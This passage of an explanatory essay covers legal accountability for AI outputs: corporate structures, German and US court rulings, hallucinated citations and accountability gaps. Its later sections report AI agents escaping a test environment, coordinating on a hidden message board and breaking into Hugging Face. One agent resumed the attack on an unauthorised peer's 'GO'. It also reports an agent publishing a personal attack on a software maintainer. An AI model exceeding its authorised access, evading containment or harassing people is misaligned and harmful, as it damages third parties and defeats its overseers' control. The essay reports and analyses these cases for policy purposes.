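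An AI system that owns property has something a court can take, which matters for accountability. However, the argument shares a weakness with the deterrence calculation, because the system must value future trade and courts must be able to recognise it as the same system later. The conflict Salib and Goldstein discuss is also very different from a refund dispute involving an airline's chatbot, where the airline can pay whether or not the chatbot has a right to own property.

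### How an algorithmic corporation would work

The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is an attempt to solve both of these problems. Arbel and colleagues, who include Salib and Goldstein, want human beings to own the company and AI systems to run it. The company would be the legal person, and the model inside it would not. Their paper, together with CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a shorter post by the same three scholars, describes an arrangement that would work roughly as follows:

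1. A human owner forms the company and discloses who ultimately benefits from it. A public register records this and any later change of ownership.
2. The government issues a key and certificate, which identify the company rather than a single agent.
3. The company acquires money, computing power and other assets in its own name.
4. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass narrower permissions on to other agents.
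5. A supplier or customer checks the certificate before dealing with an agent. Legally, a contract or payment without the certificate is not the company's act.
6. Someone with a complaint sues the company, and a court can seize its assets. The owners may also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

If the travel shop were an A-corp, a customer owed a refund could look up the company, find its owner and bring a claim, even if the agent that kept the money no longer existed. This would provide thin identity, the link from an action to a human being. The technology is familiar, since banks and browsers already verify certificates in milliseconds.

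The plan for thick identity, which means telling one lasting agent from another, is more speculative. The manager needs the company's assets to achieve its goals, so it has reason to be careful about which agents it admits. An agent with different goals and broad permissions may waste the company's money or commit an offence the company has to pay for. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to audit their helpers. They also expect companies that audit badly to run out of money, and the survivors to mostly behave like a single agent with consistent goals. Such a company would take precautions to avoid paying damages, even if none of the AI systems in it cared about the law.

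Economists often use selection to explain how ordinary companies behave, and that explanation is at least partly right. But selection works by letting companies fail, and a company can fail after it has harmed its customers. Selection may also reward harmful behavior. If courts rarely catch a certain kind of fraud, the companies that commit it will grow faster than those that don't, and they may have very little internal conflict.

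The certificate also works much better for deals than for harms to strangers. A supplier can refuse to trade with an agent that has no certificate, but an agent can harm a stranger without ever showing one. Arbel and colleagues' best answer is to control access to computing power. If cloud companies rented it only to registered companies, even a hidden action would leave a trail to whoever paid for it. An agent running on someone's own machine could still avoid this.

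Lynn LoPucki took a much darker view of companies under algorithmic control in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). LoPucki thought such companies would be useful mainly for crime and would move to whichever country regulated them least, and so argued for a ban. Arbel and colleagues reply that countries can demand registration in exchange for access to important markets and computing power. That requirement might work for a company that wants American customers, but it would do less to stop one set up to steal from them.

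### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's Congress is now considering a related idea. On 29 May 2026, the government sent it a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. El Cronista explains that existing law does not provide for a company without persons, whether human beings or legal persons with human representatives.

The bill contains two arrangements that news reports often confuse. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by an Argentine law firm, describes one of them, the automated company, as a company that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees. Article 14 would require it to declare the automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name. The company would be liable with its own assets for any harm its AI agents caused.

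The other is a new type of company modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which makes decisions through computer code and keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger shared and maintained by many computers. Its rules give humans more to do than the first type's, although it sounds more radical. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, points out that it would still need a human legal representative to sign for it where the law demands a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability would end once the company was properly registered, so it would protect early creditors more than later customers.

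Under either arrangement, the company would be the legal person, as companies already are, and the AI model would not. The change would be in who or what made the company's decisions. The government's supporters and critics both use the phrase "non-human corporation", which obscures this.

President Javier Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times*. According to Noqta, it has three parts: a commitment to leave AI development unregulated, the new kind of company, and a low corporate tax rate. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told the Senate in June that he saw no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). That may be true on average, but it doesn't help a customer who has already lost money. The objections listed in Muñoz (2026), *Sturzenegger defendió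 la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, were mostly practical and concerned liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked Milei's article within days, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. The reply in CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that AI agents will enter those systems anyway, and that the choice is whether they do so anonymously or with names and assets that the law can reach. It still argues that the Argentine bill does not answer Harari's objection. The bill would make a company pay for its agents' harms, but would not provide a register of agents, digital keys or disclosure of ultimate owners. A victim might therefore have a right to compensation but no way to find out which company owed it.

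I would be too generous to count this as a full answer to Harari, though:

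## Who answers for AI outputs under existing law?

Courts already decide who answers for AI outputs. The defendant is a human being or an ordinary company, rather than an electronic person or an automated company, and the dispute is about what connects the output to that defendant. In Moffatt's case, the connection was the airline's website. Other courts have asked whether the output was the company's own statement, whether it came from a defective product, or whether somebody had signed it. An injured person has to prove different things in each case.

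### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court's ruling against Google on 28 May 2026, contains the most detailed reasoning so far about whose statement an AI output is. Two related Munich publishers sued over AI Overviews, the summaries generated by a language model that Google shows above its ordinary search results. The parent company runs an online bookshop, Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary publishes books and magazines about technology and history.

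In January 2026, a search for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete suggested "scam" to anyone who typed the shop's name. Between them, two overviews said that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, changed their names and web addresses to avoid being traced, and sent bills after phone calls that never took place. The overviews also linked the publishers to other companies that, according to a sworn statement, had no connection to them. One source was a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publishers.

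The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, so they resubmitted the complaint. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

Earlier German case law favored Google. It distinguishes between a direct interferer, who causes a violation, and an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's violation. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* explains that courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which are liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice defended this rule in 2018, reasoning that people can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every linked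 page in advance would threaten the search engines' existence.

The Munich court held that Google was a direct interferer because the overviews were its own content. Unlike a results page, which lists links and short extracts, the overviews answered the question, sorted the features of the supposed scam under headings, and gave readers advice on what to do. More importantly, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result. The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault.

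The court thought the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to overviews. Google can't easily investigate whether a stranger's web page is true, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it summarises. People also don't need overviews to navigate the internet, since they can use ordinary links. The court was also concerned that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages never made the false claims, and if Google were liable only for obvious violations, it could ignore any claim that took some work to prove false. This resembles the philosophers' responsibility gap, but the court could close it by attributing the statement to Google, without finding anyone who deserved blame.

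At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the links and generally knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court replied that speakers normally remain liable for a statement even if others could disprove it. German press law already applies this principle to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a statement there makes sense by itself, the publisher can't rely on an article inside to correct it. Google's AI overviews also made sense by themselves and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. This seems right, and makes it doubtful that a small warning label would have protected Google from liability, though the court did not have to decide that.

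Google also relied on freedom of expression. The court classified the statement about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even if it is unreasonable. But the court gave the opinion little weight because it rested on a false connection to other companies and came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction. A philosopher who denies that language models can assert anything could still accept that Google was responsible, because the court asked only what readers would understand and which company had shown them the text.

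Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true. It pointed to bad customer reviews, but could not show that the reviews were accurate or that anyone, including its AI, had checked them. The publishers lost on two points. The court did not think an alleged link with a debt collector was damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and another statement the publishers wanted banned did not appear in the overviews.

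The court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the banned claims. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, or up to six months' detention for members of management. The judgment imposed no fine and awarded no damages, but Google must pay 80% of the court costs. Google said the texts had already disappeared after a machine-learning revision. The court was not satisfied, because the same algorithms might produce them again and Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached. An injunction is a sensible remedy for a system that keeps changing, because it binds the company whichever model it uses next.

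The ruling may be narrower than it first appears. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview only after somebody complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and again through the form. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), this duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. Checking everything in advance would be a huge task. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, in which overviews using Google's Gemini 3 model were correct 91% of the time, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. Most errors are harmless, and the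 true number is probably lower because the estimate assumes that every search produces an overview.

Google said in June that it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). The judgment was not yet final, and a higher court could still reject its reasoning.

### The Berlin ruling

On 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) refused an injunction over the same kind of summary. The claimant, part of a perfume and cosmetics group, wanted to stop the search engine from mentioning its brands in answers about "fragrance twins", which are perfumes that imitate well-known brands. When users asked for twins of a particular perfume, the AI Overview and a more conversational function called AI Mode listed sellers and linked to their websites.

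Under EU trademark law, the company had to show that the search engine's operator was itself using the brand names. This requires active conduct, some control over the use, and use in the operator's own commercial communication. The court thought the operator had only created a new format for search results, and that an ordinary user would see the links and understand that the AI was summarising other people's pages. It also thought the operator did not steer the content, because the answers depended on what third parties had published. The company's unfair-competition claim also failed, because the company sells perfume and the operator runs a search engine.

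| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | False claims linked two publishers to scams | Answers named brands alongside cheaper imitations |
| Legal basis | A company's right to protect its reputation | EU trademark law and German unfair-competition law |
| Relation to the linked pages | Key claims appeared in none of them | The answers seem to have been fairly accurate summaries |
| Main question | Was the statement Google's own? | Did the operator use the brands in its own commercial communication? |
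| Role of earlier complaints | Google failed to check the text after two notices | The claimant said that inaction after notice was not the issue |
| Result | Injunction granted on most points | Injunction refused |

These differences explain much of the disagreement. A company could be the author of a false accusation in a summary without using every brand name in it to promote its own business. But the courts also disagreed about how ordinary users understand an overview and who controls what it says, which were issues in both cases. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how the answer is structured. Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works and worries that treating every answer as the provider's own would encourage companies to suppress too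 much.

The Munich court has the better argument about control, at least when a claim is invented. The Berlin court reasoned that an answer depends on what other people have published, but nobody had published the supposed connection between the Munich publishers and the dubious companies. When a summary accurately repeats someone else's false claim, the Berlin reasoning is more persuasive, because the victim can also sue the person who made it.

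Vetrugno sees a growing consensus in favor of liability and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Frankfurt decision offers only limited support. PPC Land (2026) reports that the court accepted in principle that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may be the first to give lower courts some guidance. However, that case is about unfair competition, so it might not settle whether an overview counts as Google's own statement in claims about reputation.

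### Speaker, publisher or product in American courts

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects internet companies from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a person usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. Schneier argues that AI Overviews are different because the AI rewrites other people's words and exercises editorial discretion, much as a newspaper does. That is a plausible reading of the law, but the best-known chatbot cases have been about other questions.

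In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output wrongly described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the accusation was false, and never published it. The judge held that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact.

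Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he needed evidence that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He did not show even negligence, because he identified no precautions that a careful publisher would have taken and OpenAI had not. OpenAI's knowledge that its model sometimes made things up was not enough. He had no recoverable damages either. The case therefore did not rule out treating a chatbot's words as its developer's statement.

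The Georgia court gave more weight to warnings than the Munich court did to Google's argument about checking, but the readers were different. Riehl was a sceptical journalist with the original lawsuit at hand, whereas anyone looking up a bookshop might see an overview. Walters also wanted damages, while the Munich publishers wanted an order to stop, which doesn't require fault under German law.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may be a better test, because people appear to have believed the output. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the solar contractor sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Former customers said they had cancelled contracts after Google searches returned the claim that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. Google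 moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) explains that Google acted too late, because an earlier letter claiming more than $24 million in damages had already shown that a federal court could hear the case. This procedural ruling did not decide whose statement the output was.

Other defamation cases are still at an early stage. On 24 July 2026, a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because one of its AI summaries falsely identified him as a sex offender.

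In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She argued, among other things, that the app was a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design, such as a failure to verify users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

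The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court gave a final answer to these questions. The ruling still shows why product liability appeals to injured people. Garcia needed to establish that the company had designed and supplied something unsafe, but not that the company was asserting what the chatbot said. Product liability fits false statements less well because it can be hard to separate a design defect from an objection to the words. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes part of the product liability argument easier by expressly counting software as a product.

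Schneier proposes that the law treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires human writers is liable for their inaccuracies, and a company whose representative signs a contract is bound by it. If AI were an exception, companies would have a reason to replace staff with it to avoid paying for mistakes.

The point about incentives is convincing, but the comparison with employees leaves open what standard to apply to a chatbot. A court can judge a careless employee against a careful person in the same job. For a chatbot, it would have to choose among a careful human adviser, a typical chatbot and the company's own precautions. Walters lost partly because he could not say what more a careful company should have done.

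### Rules against blaming the AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Moffatt's claim had arisen under this law, the airline could not have escaped liability by saying that its chatbot had acted by itself.

The law leaves most other defenses open. A defendant may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. The law also does not make anyone automatically liable, so the injured person must still prove a recognised legal claim such as negligence.

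Suppose a chatbot gives a false refund rule because its developer changed the model without telling the airline. The airline could not blame the model, but it could blame the developer, who might reply that the airline should have tested the update. The customer could still face two companies blaming each other. The foreseeability defense may also allow companies to make part of the argument they cannot make directly, that the model is to blame. A company might say that it tested the system carefully and could not have predicted this particular answer, which is close to what people usually mean when they call a system autonomous. Courts will have to decide how specific the prediction needs to be. If it is enough to foresee that chatbots sometimes invent rules, the defense will rarely succeed.

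The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead customers, and it does not have to prove intent. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The case was based on the company's own advertising, so the FTC did not have to decide who is legally the speaker when a chatbot gives bad advice.

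The agency has been more divided about companies whose customers might misuse an AI tool. Also in 2024, it brought a case against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate customer reviews with specific, invented details. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a tool with lawful uses should not be illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, after Ferguson had become chairman. Under this approach, a company is responsible for its own deception even when it uses AI, but the maker of a general-purpose tool is not necessarily responsible for what its customers do with it.

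### What a lawyer's signature does

Lawyers who file invented citations have a much harder time shifting the blame. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. If the document cites a case that does not exist, the court can ask whether the lawyer looked the case up, without having to determine why a language model invented it.

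The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT for research and received several cases that did not exist. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing, but LoDuca had not read the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whom ChatGPT had falsely named as authors of the opinions.

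LoDuca could be held responsible because of his signature, even though he had not used ChatGPT or known that the citations were false. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. But the lawyers failed to check the result, and they made matters worse by standing by the cases after Avianca's lawyers said they could not find them.

Similar cases have since become common. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, and by November 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions. Many involved documents submitted by people without lawyers. Fines for lawyers are often a few thousand dollars, but some penalties are much larger. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false. Earlier that year, a retired judge overseeing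 an insurance dispute ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000.

The number of cases gives reason to doubt how well the penalties deter lawyers. A federal judge in Alabama made this point in *Johnson v. Dunn* in July 2025. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers over false citations, removed them from the case and referred them to licensing authorities instead of fining them. But the count covers only the lawyers whom courts caught, and we don't know how many others now check their citations because of these cases.

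Accountability works unusually well here, even if deterrence is imperfect. The document has a name on it, so the court knows whom to question. The case is already before a judge, so nobody has to start a separate lawsuit, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes. A database search can usually show within minutes whether a cited case exists. A lawyer who can't give a good explanation may lose money, clients and eventually the licence to practise.

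The airline's help page has few of these features. No employee signs the answers, and a customer who suspects an error may have no easy way to check. Having a person sign every reply would not help much if that person had no time to read it.

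## When does no one answer?

A lawyer who signs a brief with a false citation has trouble passing the blame to anyone else. Most AI outputs have no signature, and a harm can end with nobody answering for it even though several people helped to cause it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained how this happens with ordinary software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which describes four barriers to accountability:

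- Many hands contribute to a system, and no single contribution seems large enough to deserve the blame. Nissenbaum discusses the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all had some part in the accidents.
- People accept bugs as a fact of life, so an error that somebody could have caught comes to look like bad weather. Companies now talk about language models' false statements in much the same way.
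- The computer is a convenient scapegoat. A clerk who says that the system won't allow something usually ends the conversation, although a person decided what the system would allow.
- Companies own software and profit from it, while their licences disclaim liability for the damage it does.

Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot, and failed because Moffatt was willing to pursue a claim worth about $800. Most customers probably wouldn't bother, and the excuse would have worked on them.

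Sometimes a person does take the blame, but for something they could hardly control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can protect an automated system and its makers by taking the blame. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. People are also bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. An airline employee who had to approve hundreds of chatbot replies an hour would be in much the same position.

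In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes the "accountability sink", an arrangement that needs no scapegoat. The person who hears a complaint can't change the decision, and the complaint never reaches anyone who can. For example, passengers who lose their seats on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate attendant, who didn't set the booking policy and can't change it. A complaints chatbot could keep complaints from decision-makers even more effectively, because it can apologise to every passenger without anyone at the airline learning that they were angry.

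### The "No One to Blame" study

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) claims that some arrangements of people, companies and software make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. It considers talk of barriers too hopeful, because it suggests that someone can remove them. The paper compares being accountable to being a company director. An institution has to give the role to somebody who can perform it, and expertise alone isn't enough. If nobody in an arrangement can explain the conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences, nobody in it can be held accountable.

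To find out when this happens, they analysed 15 papers, found by searching a database for AI research that used "unaccountable" and related words, and by following citations. They then revised their list of conditions using 27 interviews they had conducted with technical, legal and other AI professionals for a broader project. The final list has 20 conditions, each with a diagnostic question. The questions include whether a specific person is accountable for bad outcomes and whether human oversight can keep up with the system.

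Nguyen and colleagues tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-looking identity on several websites, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent. Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of their 20 conditions, all except commercial pressure, people deferring to the machine's judgment, and claims that the system was too complex to govern.

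The figure of 17 is weak evidence that accountability was impossible. The researchers assessed only OpenClaw, which they chose partly for its autonomy, and they relied on three public sources. Several of the conditions also hold for practically any AI system, because no model is human or can feel punishment. Moffatt's chatbot would have met these conditions too, yet Air Canada still had to pay. The list itself has weaknesses. One researcher coded all the interviews, though the team discussed the results, and a search for "unaccountable" is likely to favor authors who already believe accountability is failing.

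Nguyen and colleagues' claim of impossibility is only that no effort can succeed while the arrangement stays the same. They think new rules or incentives could change most of the conditions. The exceptions depend on capacities they think AI systems can't have, such as remorse. For those exceptions, they suggest making people or companies liable regardless of fault, or restricting where the systems may run. In the matplotlib case, the most important missing fact was the operator's name, which a signed credential might have supplied.

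The study is more useful as a checklist. Its interviews also showed that some people who build or operate AI systems don't know about the standards that apply to them, a problem that none of the 15 papers had mentioned and that writing another standard won't do much to solve.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in without knowing whose model was behind it (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own. Agents it was testing for hacking ability had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The dates below come from these two statements and from a longer account that OpenAI published in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

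| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the agents' messages were; testing later resumed |
| 11 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in and said that it had told law enforcement |
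| 19–21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents; it connected them to the break-in on the 20th and said so publicly on the 21st |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators published their own |

Hugging Face reconstructed the sequence of events within hours from more than 17,000 logged actions. Its logs could show what the agents had done at Hugging Face, but not which model they ran on. OpenAI had records that could identify the model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for all of the agents' execution traces and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

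Outside investigators had better access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

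Their investigation covered the agents' behavior from 26 June to 13 July. It therefore left out the warning signs in May and the company's response. A court would particularly want to examine both if it were deciding whether anyone at OpenAI had been careless.

OpenAI supplied some of this itself. In July it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true but incomplete. In August it disclosed that the decisive alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and that an internal team had seen signs of trouble in May. OpenAI had also not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on this test. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

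OpenAI accepted responsibility fairly plainly. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", and SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said OpenAI had contacted his company to take responsibility. SAN also quotes a critic who thought OpenAI was really blaming the model. That seems a little unfair, since OpenAI later listed many of its own failures. OpenAI also paused some of its training at considerable cost. But it chose that consequence itself, and it did not say in its August account who had decided to run the test without the monitors.

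The moral puzzle about responsibility gaps hardly arises here, because OpenAI left out precautions it already used elsewhere. It is less clear that anyone can impose a consequence. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced on 3 August that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. Alabama followed with a subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law, asking for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about a model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. By 2 October, California had also served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can force OpenAI to explain itself, but a penalty would still require that it had broken a law.

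Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI's announcement. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, so without that review they might never have known they had anything to complain about.

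### Why computer-crime law may reach no one

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an obvious charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

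Each possible defendant lacks something the law requires. The agents got into the computers, but they aren't legal persons, so a court can't try them. OpenAI's employees are legal persons, but the company says no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI can be a defendant, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

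Cohen and colleagues see a possible way around the problem in a clause of the Act that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to run a very capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and some connection to the outside world. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction.

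A weakness of this argument is that, in that clause, recklessness applies to the damage, and somebody must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Robert Morris released a program he had designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI put its agents in an environment it had designed to contain them. *Morris* would be a better precedent against a company that deliberately let its agents loose on the internet.

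In June 2026, an executive order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. A president can change prosecutors' priorities by executive order, but can't remove the Act's intent requirement that way.

Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over a violation, so they face the same problem with intent. Ordinary negligence law doesn't require intent, and Hugging Face could use OpenAI's August account as evidence of carelessness. It might still struggle to recover its losses, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm. Weil's "no one" is therefore more convincing about crimes than about civil claims, though a victim of an AI break-in can't be confident of winning a civil suit.

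### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Of those who thought they alone could hear it, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were also listening.

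*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found a similar pattern among AI agents doing software and consulting work. Teams of agents acted less safely than a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained much of the difference. Agents in a team checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or leave it to someone else. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably fix this. Teams did better when one agent served as safety lead, or when a coordinator gave everyone a written safety specification.

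The Hugging Face agents show how badly a group can handle authority. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped after recognising that it shouldn't harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent, which nobody had authorised to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. The mistake resembles the one in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, where models resumed a promise on a bystander's word. However, some of the agents that found the message board refused to join in.

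Naming a safety lead takes little effort, so companies that run teams of agents should probably try it. OpenAI couldn't have done so in this case, because it had intended the agents to work separately and didn't know they were working as a team. An AI safety lead also has no salary or licence to lose, so it may prevent harm without giving an injured person anyone to hold to account.

OpenAI has made a similar change among its human staff. It is writing clearer rules about which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. If someone ignores a later warning, the rules should at least allow an investigator to find out who was responsible for acting on it.

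### Proposed remedies

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. Lawsuits can only provide that guarantee if the law makes creators liable, and several proposals are meant to ensure that it does.

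*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a classification by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, who take their categories from medieval English law on animals. They classify an AI system by how dangerous it is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it. New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, is a Pomeranian because it is fairly harmless and has an owner who must put things right. A system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is a fox, which people mostly tolerate. A dangerous system that nobody controls is a wolf, an animal that medieval communities killed.

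The scheme, still an academic proposal, sensibly separates danger from ownership, but a system can move from one category to another, often just when it does harm. Farrar treats the Hugging Face incident as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents seem more like pit bulls that got out of the yard, since they had an owner who came forward. The victim of a real wolf would have nobody to sue, so the category mainly serves as a reason to prevent such systems from existing.

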